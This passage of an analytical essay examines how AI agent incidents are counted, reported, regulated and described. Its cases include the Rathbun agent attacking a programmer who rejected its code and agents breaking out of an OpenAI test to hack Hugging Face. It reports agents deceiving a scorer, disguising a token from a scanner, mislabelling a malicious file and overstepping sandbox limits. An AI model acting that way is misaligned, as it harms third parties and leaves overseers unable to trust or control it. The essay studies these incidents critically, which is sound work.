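Here i and j are the scores that two raters give a post, O is how often each pair of scores occurred, and E is how often it would occur by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Because the difference between the scores is squared, large disagreements count much more than small ones. Two human experts reached a kappa of 0.70 with each other, and Claude reached 0.77 with their combined judgement.

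That is good agreement, but all the raters were looking at the same screenshots. If a user had left out the instruction that caused the behaviour, the raters could all agree and still be wrong. Small differences in scoring would also change the total a lot, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. A 5 means that scheming or something related seems more plausible than an ordinary explanation, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post isn't fully credible. Only 30 scored 7 or more.

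Many of the incidents also don't meet the study's own definition of scheming. The researchers counted "scheming-related" behaviour, so an agent that disobeyed openly could qualify. Some examples rely on what an AI admitted when its user confronted it. In one, an agent recommended a design that kept it in charge of other systems, then confessed to a "control bias". As the Replit and PocketOS cases showed, such confessions are weak evidence of why a system acted as it did. The researchers warn that poor understanding of instructions could explain the more serious harms they collected. These include the Kiro disruption, which they attribute to the agent's decision without mentioning Amazon's claim of user error.

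The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. So the increase wasn't just a result of more people posting about scheming. But OpenClaw and several models built for agent work came out during those months, and more people using agents would mean more incidents even if the agents behaved no worse. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many times agents had worked without trouble, which can't be determined from posts on X. The study does establish that people using agents for ordinary work regularly report disobedience and deception of kinds that researchers had mostly documented in experiments. It also found that the AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of these cases.

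The Rathbun case scored 8 out of 9, the highest in the study. Shaffer Shane and colleagues wrote that the agent had acted outside its instructions and its deployer's intentions, which is more definite than the evidence allows. They cite the file that the anonymous operator published, which tells the agent not to stand down but doesn't call for an attack on anyone. On Shambaugh's estimates, there is a one in four chance that a person was behind the attack. If so, the study's most serious example of scheming would be ordinary harassment using AI.

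### What happened to the study in the news

*Controller Error*, a newsletter post drafted with the help of AI, quotes the Guardian's report that Rathbun "tried to shame its human controller", who had blocked it from doing something. But Shambaugh had never controlled the agent. He was a stranger who had turned down its code, as the CLTR study made clear. The Guardian's version describes a machine turning on its owner and leaves out the person who set the agent up and let it run.

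When *Controller Error* was posted, the Guardian hadn't corrected the mistake, though the post's writer had reported it to the journalist. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* also says that Rathbun shamed its "human controller", which suggests that somebody copied the error. *Controller Error* blames a preference for Frankenstein stories. That may be right, but in most of the study's examples an agent defies its own user, so a journalist in a hurry could easily have assumed the same here. The post's writer also wrongly believed at first that the Guardian had invented the link to the study, because the study doesn't name the agent and a search for "Rathbun" found nothing.

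Other outlets made the findings sound broader than they were. Common Dreams reported that chatbots were "increasingly going rogue", although the researchers had said they couldn't tell whether AI systems had become more inclined to scheme.

The coverage then became an entry in the OECD's monitor. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) treats the whole study as one AI incident, so the same set of events can count as 698 incidents in one collection and one in another. The software labelled 14 of the 15 articles listed in the entry as incidents and the other as a hazard, on the grounds that no direct harm had been reported, although all 15 were about the same research. An entry from the previous day, OECD's *AI Chatbots Reinforce Harmful Behaviors and Ignore Commands* (2026), covers both research on chatbots that flatter their users and reports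 of agents that ignore commands.

### The Rathbun case coded twice

An editor could record the Rathbun case as something the agent did or as something its operator allowed to happen. The table shows how the two records might look if the operator's account is true.

| Entry | As the agent's act | As the operator's negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI agent attacks programmer who rejected its code | Unsupervised AI agent defames programmer |
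| Deployer | MJ Rathbun | An anonymous person |
| Cause | The agent tried to pressure a person into accepting its code | The operator gave it a combative personality and didn't check what it published |
| Intent | To get the code accepted, or to retaliate | No intent to harm, but a foreseeable risk |
| Main evidence | The attack itself, and how quickly it followed the rejection | The personality file and the operator's messages |
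| Similar cases | Agents that manipulate or threaten people | People who leave powerful tools unattended |
| Likely remedy | Train models not to retaliate | Make operators identifiable and liable |

Both records describe the same blog post and the same victim, and both could be accurate, but researchers using them would reach different totals. The AI Incident Database groups "variants", meaning cases with the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first one reported. An editor who thinks the cause was the agent's behaviour would look for other agents that retaliate. One who thinks it was negligence might group the case with those where other unsupervised agents spammed strangers or spent their owners' money.

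The evidence for negligence is slightly stronger, because the operator admitted to barely supervising the agent and had little reason to invent that. But an editor who recorded only negligence would leave out the agent's unusual behavior. Many people leave agents unsupervised, and few of those agents research a stranger and publish an attack on him. Both records would be wrong if the operator secretly ordered the attack.

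### When a reporting duty depends on a word

A journalist can call an agent deceptive without any legal consequences, but the same description may affect whether a developer has to report an incident to the authorities.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Three of the four kinds listed in the law as enacted require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

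Under this wording, it matters whom the model deceived. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, Mythos 5 invented identities to mislead a programmer, who wasn't its developer. The agents in the Hugging Face incident came closer to deceiving their developer, because they altered their own transcripts to fool a scorer they believed OpenAI was using. Lawyers could argue about whether a scorer counts as "monitoring" and whether the behaviour showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A company could more easily argue that it had nothing to report if it described the behaviour as cheating on a test rather than as deceiving the developer.

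The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered a model "autonomously" doing something that no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law, so the June wording isn't a reliable guide to what developers must do now. Such a test is also hard to apply. Rathbun's operator hadn't requested an attack but had told the agent to answer people without asking first, and a lawyer could use that to argue either side.

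Article 73 of the EU's AI Act avoids the problem by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which the Act defines by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition doesn't depend on whether the system deceived anyone. But a provider still has to decide whether its system caused the harm, so a dispute over "user error" could affect what it reports. The high-risk category also depends mainly on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants, so a coding agent that deletes a company's database will usually fall outside it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the reporting deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, and argue that officials responding to an emergency might need the information within minutes.

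None of these laws would clearly have required anyone to report the Rathbun case. It became public because the victim had a blog.

### Why companies might keep quiet

A company that searches its own logs and publishes what it finds will have more entries in incident databases than a company that never looks. Anthropic's three break-ins in July became worldwide news because the company disclosed them. If readers judge how dangerous a company's models are by its number of entries, they penalise it for being open. Companies also gain little from adding their side to the record. The AI Incident Database began inviting developers and deployers to respond in 2023, but by March 2025 only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had a response.

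Independent investigators have to consider incentives too. In a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other developers from such investigations had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments on matters unrelated to confidential information.

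METR stands by its conclusions, and few organisations would have volunteered any of this. But reporters base their headlines on a report's emphasis and tone at least as much as on its data, and databases then base their entries on the news coverage. The footnote doesn't identify which passages changed, so readers can't tell whether any of them originally made OpenAI look worse.

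## What lawmakers and companies learn from incidents

Lawmakers seldom see an agent's log. They hear about an incident from staff, lobbyists and the news, usually after somebody has said what caused it. In a 1989 article on "causal stories", the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people fight over these stories because each one assigns responsibility for a problem and makes somebody the obvious person to fix it. Her argument suggests that how people explain an agent incident will determine how they respond. Those who believe a rogue AI escaped will want to limit what AI can do or pause its development, those who blame a negligent operator will want liability and security rules, and those who think the affair was marketing will want nothing done.

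Some of the bills and statements since July 2026 fit this prediction, but many people have told one story and proposed the remedy that follows from a different one.

### Reacting to an event and learning from it

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events", which draw political attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), he described them as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm, or at least point to greater harm to come, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description well. It did limited damage but suggested that more capable agents could do far more.

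In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland distinguished between reacting to an event and learning from it. After a disaster, attention rises, interest groups mobilise and a legislature may pass a law, but none of this proves that anyone has learned from it. Birkland looked for evidence that people had discussed the causes and chosen a measure that addressed them. If a law passes without that discussion, legislators may just be copying a measure from elsewhere. The measures are rarely new, because advocates have often been promoting them for years and use the disaster to win support.

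The remedy for an incident may be only loosely connected to the popular story about it. When the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, most people heard about a drunken captain. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation listed the captain's drinking among the causes, along with an exhausted third mate, a company that had not provided a rested crew, and an ineffective Coast Guard traffic service. In 1990, after more than a decade of deadlock, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. It tightened checks on sailors' drinking, but it also went beyond the popular story by raising shipowners' liability and requiring double hulls.

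Accident researchers have long worried that investigators end an inquiry too early when they find "human error." Every cause has causes of its own, so investigators have to stop somewhere. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that they tend to stop at a familiar explanation with a known cure. An operator's mistake is convenient because a company can retrain or dismiss the operator. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, argues that investigators should start from the mistake and ask why the action seemed sensible to the person at the time.

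Calling an agent incident "user error" can end the inquiry into it. Amazon attributed the Kiro disruption to the engineer's permissions, which it could correct, and didn't explain why the agent chose to delete a live environment. Calling an agent "rogue" can also end an inquiry, because it places the cause inside the agent. A reader who accepts that label has little reason to ask why so many of OpenAI's test tasks were impossible, or why nobody passed on the warnings from May. OpenAI addressed both points in the report it published on 26 August, but by then members of Congress had already introduced several bills.

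### What sponsors said about the incidents

The AI Kill Switch Act fits the prediction best. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency such as a loss of control. A company that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

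Rep. Ted Lieu said that powerful AI systems "can go rogue" or "even resist human intervention", and pointed to the OpenAI attack, according to an article on his office's website. The Washington Examiner linked the attack to a House bill in its headline, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" in October.

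But Lieu's second reason was the White House's recent clampdowns on advanced models over security risks. In one of these, Roll Call explains, the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models in June after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The concern there was that people would misuse AI, which can happen without an agent going rogue.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in September of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called it "science fiction come to life" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). On 3 December he introduced the MONITOR Act, under which a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The incidents that alarmed him may not have prompted the bill. In September he singled out a different remedy, independent monitors inside the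 companies, and wrote that he had been hearing about the threat to humanity for years. The headings of his December press release, reproduced by Targeted News Service, call for oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development without naming an incident. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

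The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act put more of the blame on companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes all three. Jacobs, a Democrat, complained that the industry regulates itself even though its models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Don Beyer, also a Democrat, referred to "recent AI incidents" without describing any. Celeste Maloy, a Republican, didn't mention incidents and said that companies should be able to show they had "done their homework". They supported the same bill for somewhat different reasons, so we can't use one sponsor's wording to explain it.

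The best-known call to slow AI down started from a worry about how fast AI might improve, which would be a reason to want a way to slow it even if no agent had ever left its sandbox. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter opens by explaining that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It also suggests that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (Reece, 2026).

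Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, gave a similar reason on 30 November when he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His proposed agreement would also cover disclosing incidents, but the loss of control he described was much larger than anything that happened in July.

### Whether the remedies fit the July attack

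If lawmakers learned from the attack in Birkland's sense, their remedies should address what went wrong. The table compares the main remedies with the record of the attack.

| Remedy | Where it appears | What it might have changed in July |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown orders | AI Kill Switch Act | Little. OpenAI was able to stop its agents but didn't notice in time what they were doing. |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | Little by itself. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. |
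| Government testing before internal use | SAFE AI Act | Possibly a lot, if the testers had watched the agents closely. But the attack itself began in a test. |
| Liability to third parties | SAFE AI Act, CLAIM Act | Nothing once the attack was under way, but OpenAI would have had more reason to secure its tests. |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE AI Act | Unclear. A weaker model might not have found a way out, but it might still have tried to cheat. |
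| Incident reporting | AI Kill Switch Act, FRONTIER Act | An early warning, if the rules had covered what OpenAI staff saw in May. |

A kill switch, the remedy people most often link to the word "rogue", is among the worst fits for OpenAI's incident. It is useful when people know that an agent is out of control but can't stop it, and OpenAI's problem was that it didn't know. Lieu could answer that he is preparing for the next incident, and agents did gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. The switch may well be worth having, because an agent with that access might one day interfere with its own shutdown, but that argument rests on a forecast about future agents.

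Security rules fit better, although they may not be enough. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack for METR, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they have the same motives. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports her conclusion that AI companies, researchers and governments need minimum standards so that models stop trying to cheat on tests. She wants uniformly enforced "rules of the road". Cotra attributes motives to the agents more readily than most sceptics would, but she proposes common standards rather than a ban.

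### Remedies that belong to a different story

A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. The letter, published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories, described models "escaping human oversight and even committing cybersecurity crimes". This is strong wording, since "crimes" usually implies an intent to do wrong. Yet the coalition asked for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits, much as it might for aircraft or medicines. The coalition also wrote that the summer's events should make it "clear" that advanced AI poses catastrophic and plausibly existential risks. That claim goes too far, because the incidents are evidence that companies can't reliably control their agents but don't establish how much worse things could get.

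Companies have also chosen remedies that don't match their own accounts of incidents. In July OpenAI made the attack sound minor by calling its agents "hyperfocused", but it paused some development of new models in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer.

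On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. A chief executive has reasons to say this whether or not it is true, and the four break-ins Anthropic had disclosed that year may have influenced the decision more than he acknowledged. But by his account, people can decide to pause because of a general worry about where AI is heading.

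Several lawmakers have proposed both limiting AI and holding companies liable. The draft SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three main bills, does both. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft in which negotiators combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block models. Representative Lori Trahan supports both remedies in separate bills. Her revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models, and her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls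 out AI liability proposal*).

These combinations make sense because an incident can have more than one cause, so lawmakers don't have to choose between the stories. In July, an agent disregarded a limit it had recognised, and the company neglected to watch the agent.

The third part of the prediction, that people who see the incidents as marketing will do nothing, is hard to test because Congress doesn't act on most issues. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had passed 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Earlier that month, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) noted that the Senate was in recess until the 14th while incidents accumulated. The congressional calendar explains the delay at least as well as any belief that the companies had exaggerated.

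### Bills that were older than the news

Several of the summer's bills appeared too soon for OpenAI's admission to have inspired them. Senator Mark Warner introduced one on the day of the admission, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It would set up testing before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The original bill text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a printing time of 10:56 the next morning, and the bill is too complex to have been drafted overnight. Its main ideas were older. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft from June that already required third-party audits, published plans for managing catastrophic risk, and protection for whistleblowers.

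Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a statement in which Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, spoke of reporting "serious safety incidents" but named none. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk starts at serious injury or death for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack came nowhere near that threshold, so people drafting a bill around it would probably have set a lower one.

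Birkland found that after other disasters, too, advocates attached measures they already wanted to the latest event. The attack may have won those measures more support and made legislators hurry, but the wording of the coverage can't have produced proposals that predated it. Even a sponsor who cites an incident may be doing so to sell the bill. Lawmakers were also hearing from whistleblowers and the companies' employees, and an election was approaching.

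The press releases often use the word "rogue" when they mention kill switches, but we can't tell from them alone whether the word led anyone to support the switch. Researchers could find better evidence in the bills' revisions. If the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act changed a clause after METR's report and said the report was the reason, that would be good evidence that they had learned from it. Interviews with the staff who wrote the clauses would also help.

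### How a statute should describe an AI

The wording of a law matters more directly, because courts have to apply it. In May, two months before the attack, the Washington think tank Brookings warned lawmakers about describing AI in human terms in legislation. Its *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that a phrase like "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between producing an output and choosing to act on it. People and institutions choose a system's training data, thresholds and uses, and vague wording can make their responsibility harder to see.

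Brookings recommends that statutes reserve "decide" for people and institutions, describe systems with technical verbs such as "classify" and "rank", and name the developer, deployer and operator. For example, a rule could specify which contractor runs a face-matching algorithm, who developed it, and how close a match must be, instead of stating that "AI verifies identity".

This is good advice for face-matching or hiring software, where one person sets the threshold and another acts on the result, but it is harder to follow for agents. Brookings states that AI systems do not choose their objectives, and OpenAI did choose the overall objective of its test. But nobody had asked the agents to deceive a scorer, so a law that covers such behaviour has to describe actions that no person chose.

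The SAFE AI Act draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, shows that a law can treat the model as the one that acts and still hold the developer liable. Dog-bite laws work the same way, since saying that the dog bit someone doesn't excuse its owner. The experiments on blame also gave little support to the idea that agentive wording by itself protects companies, and it matters more whether the law names someone who is liable.

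The second argument from Brookings is stronger. A regulator can't check whether a system "sees" or "understands", so rules that use these words are hard to enforce. "Go rogue" would cause the same problem in a statute, since it could mean disobeying an instruction, leaving a sandbox or resisting a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves some of this problem to the government's cybersecurity agency, which would have to decide which incidents count.

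### Who gains from new rules

People who call the incidents marketing often suspect regulatory capture as well. *AI Experts Say That the 'Rogue AI' Scare Was Overblown* (Bolt, 2026) continues its headline with "and Big AI Has Plenty to Gain". There is some support for this suspicion, because the employees' letter may be less independent than it looks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter.

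In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety. That would be regulatory capture through weak rules, rather than through heavy rules that only rich firms could afford to follow. The remedy would be stronger rules, and opposing all regulation would help the company.

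In the same post where he wrote about "rogue collusive" agents, Schiff warned that regulation must not "lock in monopolies". So a lawmaker can be alarmed by the agents and suspicious of the companies at once. The way to check a bill for regulatory capture is to read its text. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so it would do little to help them against small rivals. A clause that overrides stronger state laws, like the one in the Senate draft, would clearly benefit the big companies, but none of the three main bills contains one.

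### The case for an independent investigator

When METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, many readers on AI safety forums praised the investigators but criticised the terms OpenAI had given them. They objected to the redactions, the short period covered, the list of seven questions set by the company, and its control over whether the investigators would ever get such access again. One commenter argued that no other industry would call this independent, and that the law should require companies to accept outside investigators after any incident above a certain severity. Others were more generous and noted that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its data proved inadequate. Both sides have a point, but when access is voluntary, a company can also refuse it.

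The commenter's model was the NTSB. The board chooses what to investigate within its remit and can compel companies to hand over evidence. It looks for the probable causes of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or write regulations. US law also bars people suing for damages from using the board's report as evidence, which gives companies less reason to fight over its conclusions. Such a body would suit agent incidents because it doesn't have to pick one culprit. The NTSB attributed the Exxon Valdez accident to failures by the captain, the mate, the company and the Coast Guard.

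Aircraft makers and airlines take part in the board's investigations as "parties" because they understand their own machines, and critics have complained that this gives them too much influence. An AI investigator would depend on companies even more, at least at first, since few people outside them know how the newest models work. But the board controls its final report, which is an important difference from METR's arrangement. A company can submit its own findings but can't delete the board's.

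Agents make mistakes constantly, and no agency could investigate every deleted folder, so a law would have to set a threshold. A threshold based on damage would have missed the warnings at OpenAI in May, which caused almost no damage. The law might work better if it included cases in which an agent reached an outside system without permission, whether or not it did any harm there. Companies would worry about their trade secrets, although the NTSB already handles confidential designs.

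The White House has chosen a more limited measure. Its new Super Intelligence Force gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Auditors may catch weaknesses before an incident, but the companies that hire them can also replace them. An audit of general practice is also no substitute for investigating a specific incident.

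An investigator would also need the model. METR couldn't replay the July attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of it. After a crash, American airlines have to preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until investigators are done with them. A similar rule could require AI companies to keep the model, the logs and the test environment in working order, and it wouldn't depend on Congress agreeing on a definition of "rogue".

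## How to describe an incident accurately

Reporters have to describe an incident within hours, usually before any investigator has seen the logs. Several groups have offered them rules, mostly about words to avoid. Avoiding a word can prevent a mistake, but readers also need facts about the agent, such as what it had permission to do.

### Advice from the Associated Press

Many newsrooms follow the Associated Press (AP) stylebook. Meir announced its first guidance on AI in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. The guidance told journalists not to give AI systems human characteristics or gendered pronouns, and to remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims. On 23 September 2026, the stylebook's account on X posted a blunter statement: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand."

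Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, collected the angry replies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, a robot in the *Transformers* films, as mourning and loving. He argued that people use such words all the time without meaning them literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI insisted that AIs "clearly" think and understand.

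All three work for AI developers, and Dean Ball's claim is good advertising. But Rozenshtein and Shevlin have a point regardless of who employs them. The four verbs in AP's sentence need different kinds of evidence. Nobody can tell from a log whether a system feels anything. But whether an agent understood that a server was off limits is partly a question about its behaviour, and investigators have tested that.

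AP's advice on what to include is more useful. According to Columbia Journalism Review, AP wants journalists to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and who could be affected. A reporter can do this without deciding whether the system has a mind. For an agent incident, though, the list leaves out what people had told the agent to do, what it was apparently working towards, and whether it was in a test. Roush reported that AP's entry on agents, added in May, describes systems designed to act autonomously on somebody's behalf, so a reporter covering one will sometimes have to describe a choice that no person made.

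Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) give similar advice in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. They want writers to treat a system as a product and describe its function and effects. Instead of "The chatbot changed its mind", they suggest "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs", wording that would have worked well for Grok's conflicting apologies.

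It works less well for some of the headlines they criticise, such as "Anthropic's New AI Model Shows Ability to Deceive and Blackmail". Claude Opus 4 did turn to blackmail in a test, but the headline leaves out the test and the fictional victim, and removing "deceive" wouldn't fix that.

### Replacing the human terms

Inie, Zukerman and Bender (2026, *First Monday*) sorted the human terms people use for AI into eight categories, including words for thinking, emotion and communication, comparisons with human jobs, and verbs that present the software as the one acting. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, lists four risks the three researchers see in such language, including misplaced trust and confusion about who is accountable.

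*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised researchers for naming the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. This is a good test for journalists too, and the evidence may still turn out to be convincing.

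In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), Bender and Inie suggest replacements for anthropomorphic terms. Some are improvements, such as "automatic transcription" for "speech recognition", because the new term tells people what the software is for. They replace "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which most newspaper readers would need explained. They like its ugly acronym but are open to better ideas.

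Another proposal is to replace "goal" with "success condition", which would make the Hugging Face attack impossible to explain. The agents were trying to fool a stricter scorer than the one OpenAI was using, so a writer needs some way to distinguish what they were working towards from the real success condition.

They also suggest making people the subject of the sentence, so that "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". This is right when a person directed the step being described. But "OpenAI used software to break into Hugging Face" would wrongly imply that the company intended the break-in.

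*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) focuses more on the assumptions behind the words, such as the assumption that a language model has to reason in natural language. People make a similar assumption when they read an agent's chain of thought as a complete record of how it reached a decision.

### Role play, and the case for human terms

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character. A writer can then use everyday words to discuss what the character knows or regrets without claiming that the model knows or regrets anything. This approach suits the PocketOS confession, in which the model wrote roughly what a mortified engineer might write after losing a customer's data.

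The idea that an AI is playing a part is less helpful for describing its actions. An actor who plays a burglar on stage doesn't steal anything, but OpenAI's agents used real credentials on real servers, so Hugging Face had intruders even if the agents were playing the part of hackers.

Role play matters most in staged tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses a test whose prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. A model that gives false answers in this test may only be playing its part, without "deceptive intent". When the researchers asked models how plausible the test's prompts were, larger and newer models generally rated most of them implausible. A journalist who writes about a lying AI should therefore mention when the prompt gave it something to hide.

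Alex Mallen, who helped Patel with his essay, told Axios that it is "extremely hard to talk about what went on in this incident" without humanising language. He compared earlier cheating by AI to students looking at an answer sheet, and said the July incident was more like the whole class secretly getting together to break into the teacher's office and rewrite their answers from the key. The comparison supports his point because it quickly conveys the scale and the cooperation. But it is wrong about two things. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and the office they broke into belonged to a stranger, not their teacher.

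People who reject Mallen's language may still agree with him about the events. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reproduces the post in which Anil Seth called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". In the same post, Seth accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that testing needed to improve massively.

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) argues that describing agents in human terms also leads to better predictions. Someone who expects agents to behave roughly like people can easily explain why they divided up work, accepted losses for the group and sometimes refused to cooperate, while someone who sees only a computer program needs a new theory for each behavior. Goedecke isn't claiming that agents have inner lives, since people also say that Amazon "wants" something without meaning that it has one.

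This is a strong argument, but he chose examples that suit it. If 700 people had joined a break-in that many of them knew was unauthorised, somebody would probably have reported it. METR found no agent that reported it. In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, Cheung therefore separates a weak form of anthropomorphism, which uses human terms to predict behaviour, from a strong form, which treats the agent as human in every respect. The strong form can also make people complacent, because they may reason that no human would go to such lengths for a stupid test, so an agent won't either.

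### Testing the hard words

Writers do need some human verbs, and they can check each one against the log.

"Tried" is the easiest verb to defend. An agent tries to do something if it directs its actions at a result and changes its approach when something blocks it. When a scanner began rejecting files that contained a secret token, one of the agents in the Hugging Face incident noted that it should disguise the token. Without this verb, a writer could hardly report a failed attempt. METR, for example, saw agents build easier versions of the programs they had to attack and experiment with swapping them for the originals, but never saw the swap succeed.

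A report should say that an agent "decided" to do something only if there is evidence that it considered an alternative. One agent found that a shared file had vanished and that the agent in charge of it wasn't answering. It considered whether leaving the file missing was worse than breaking the rule that only the other agent could write it. Then it announced a countdown and uploaded its own copy when nobody objected. "Decided" is fair there because the agent compared two options. In many reports, the word only adds a hint of deliberation, and "the agent deleted the database" would be enough.

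"Deceived" is harder to use accurately. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language models playing the party game *Among Us*, describes deception as making a false claim, hiding information or speaking in ways that encourage a false belief. A writer who uses the word should be able to name the misleading message, its audience and what the agent stood to gain.

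One agent in the July attack described a malicious file as "parser format validation", which was an attempt to deceive whoever or whatever checked the file. The agents also worked on ways to deceive OpenAI's scorer, but they didn't deceive it, because it never read their transcripts. The Replit agent was wrong that Jason Lemkin couldn't restore his data, but there is no sign that it gained from the mistake, so "wrongly told him" is enough. Bender and Inie object even to "told" and "lied", since both imply a wish to communicate. But if writers say only that an agent "produced incorrect output", readers can't tell whether it put a false label on an attack or got a date wrong.

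Writers lose least by giving up the word "wanted". Cheung shows that it can describe outward behaviour that serves an aim, but many readers will also take it to mean a feeling. "Was looking for" conveys the aim without the feeling. The claim that an agent *didn't* want to do harm also needs evidence, and often only a replay test can provide it.

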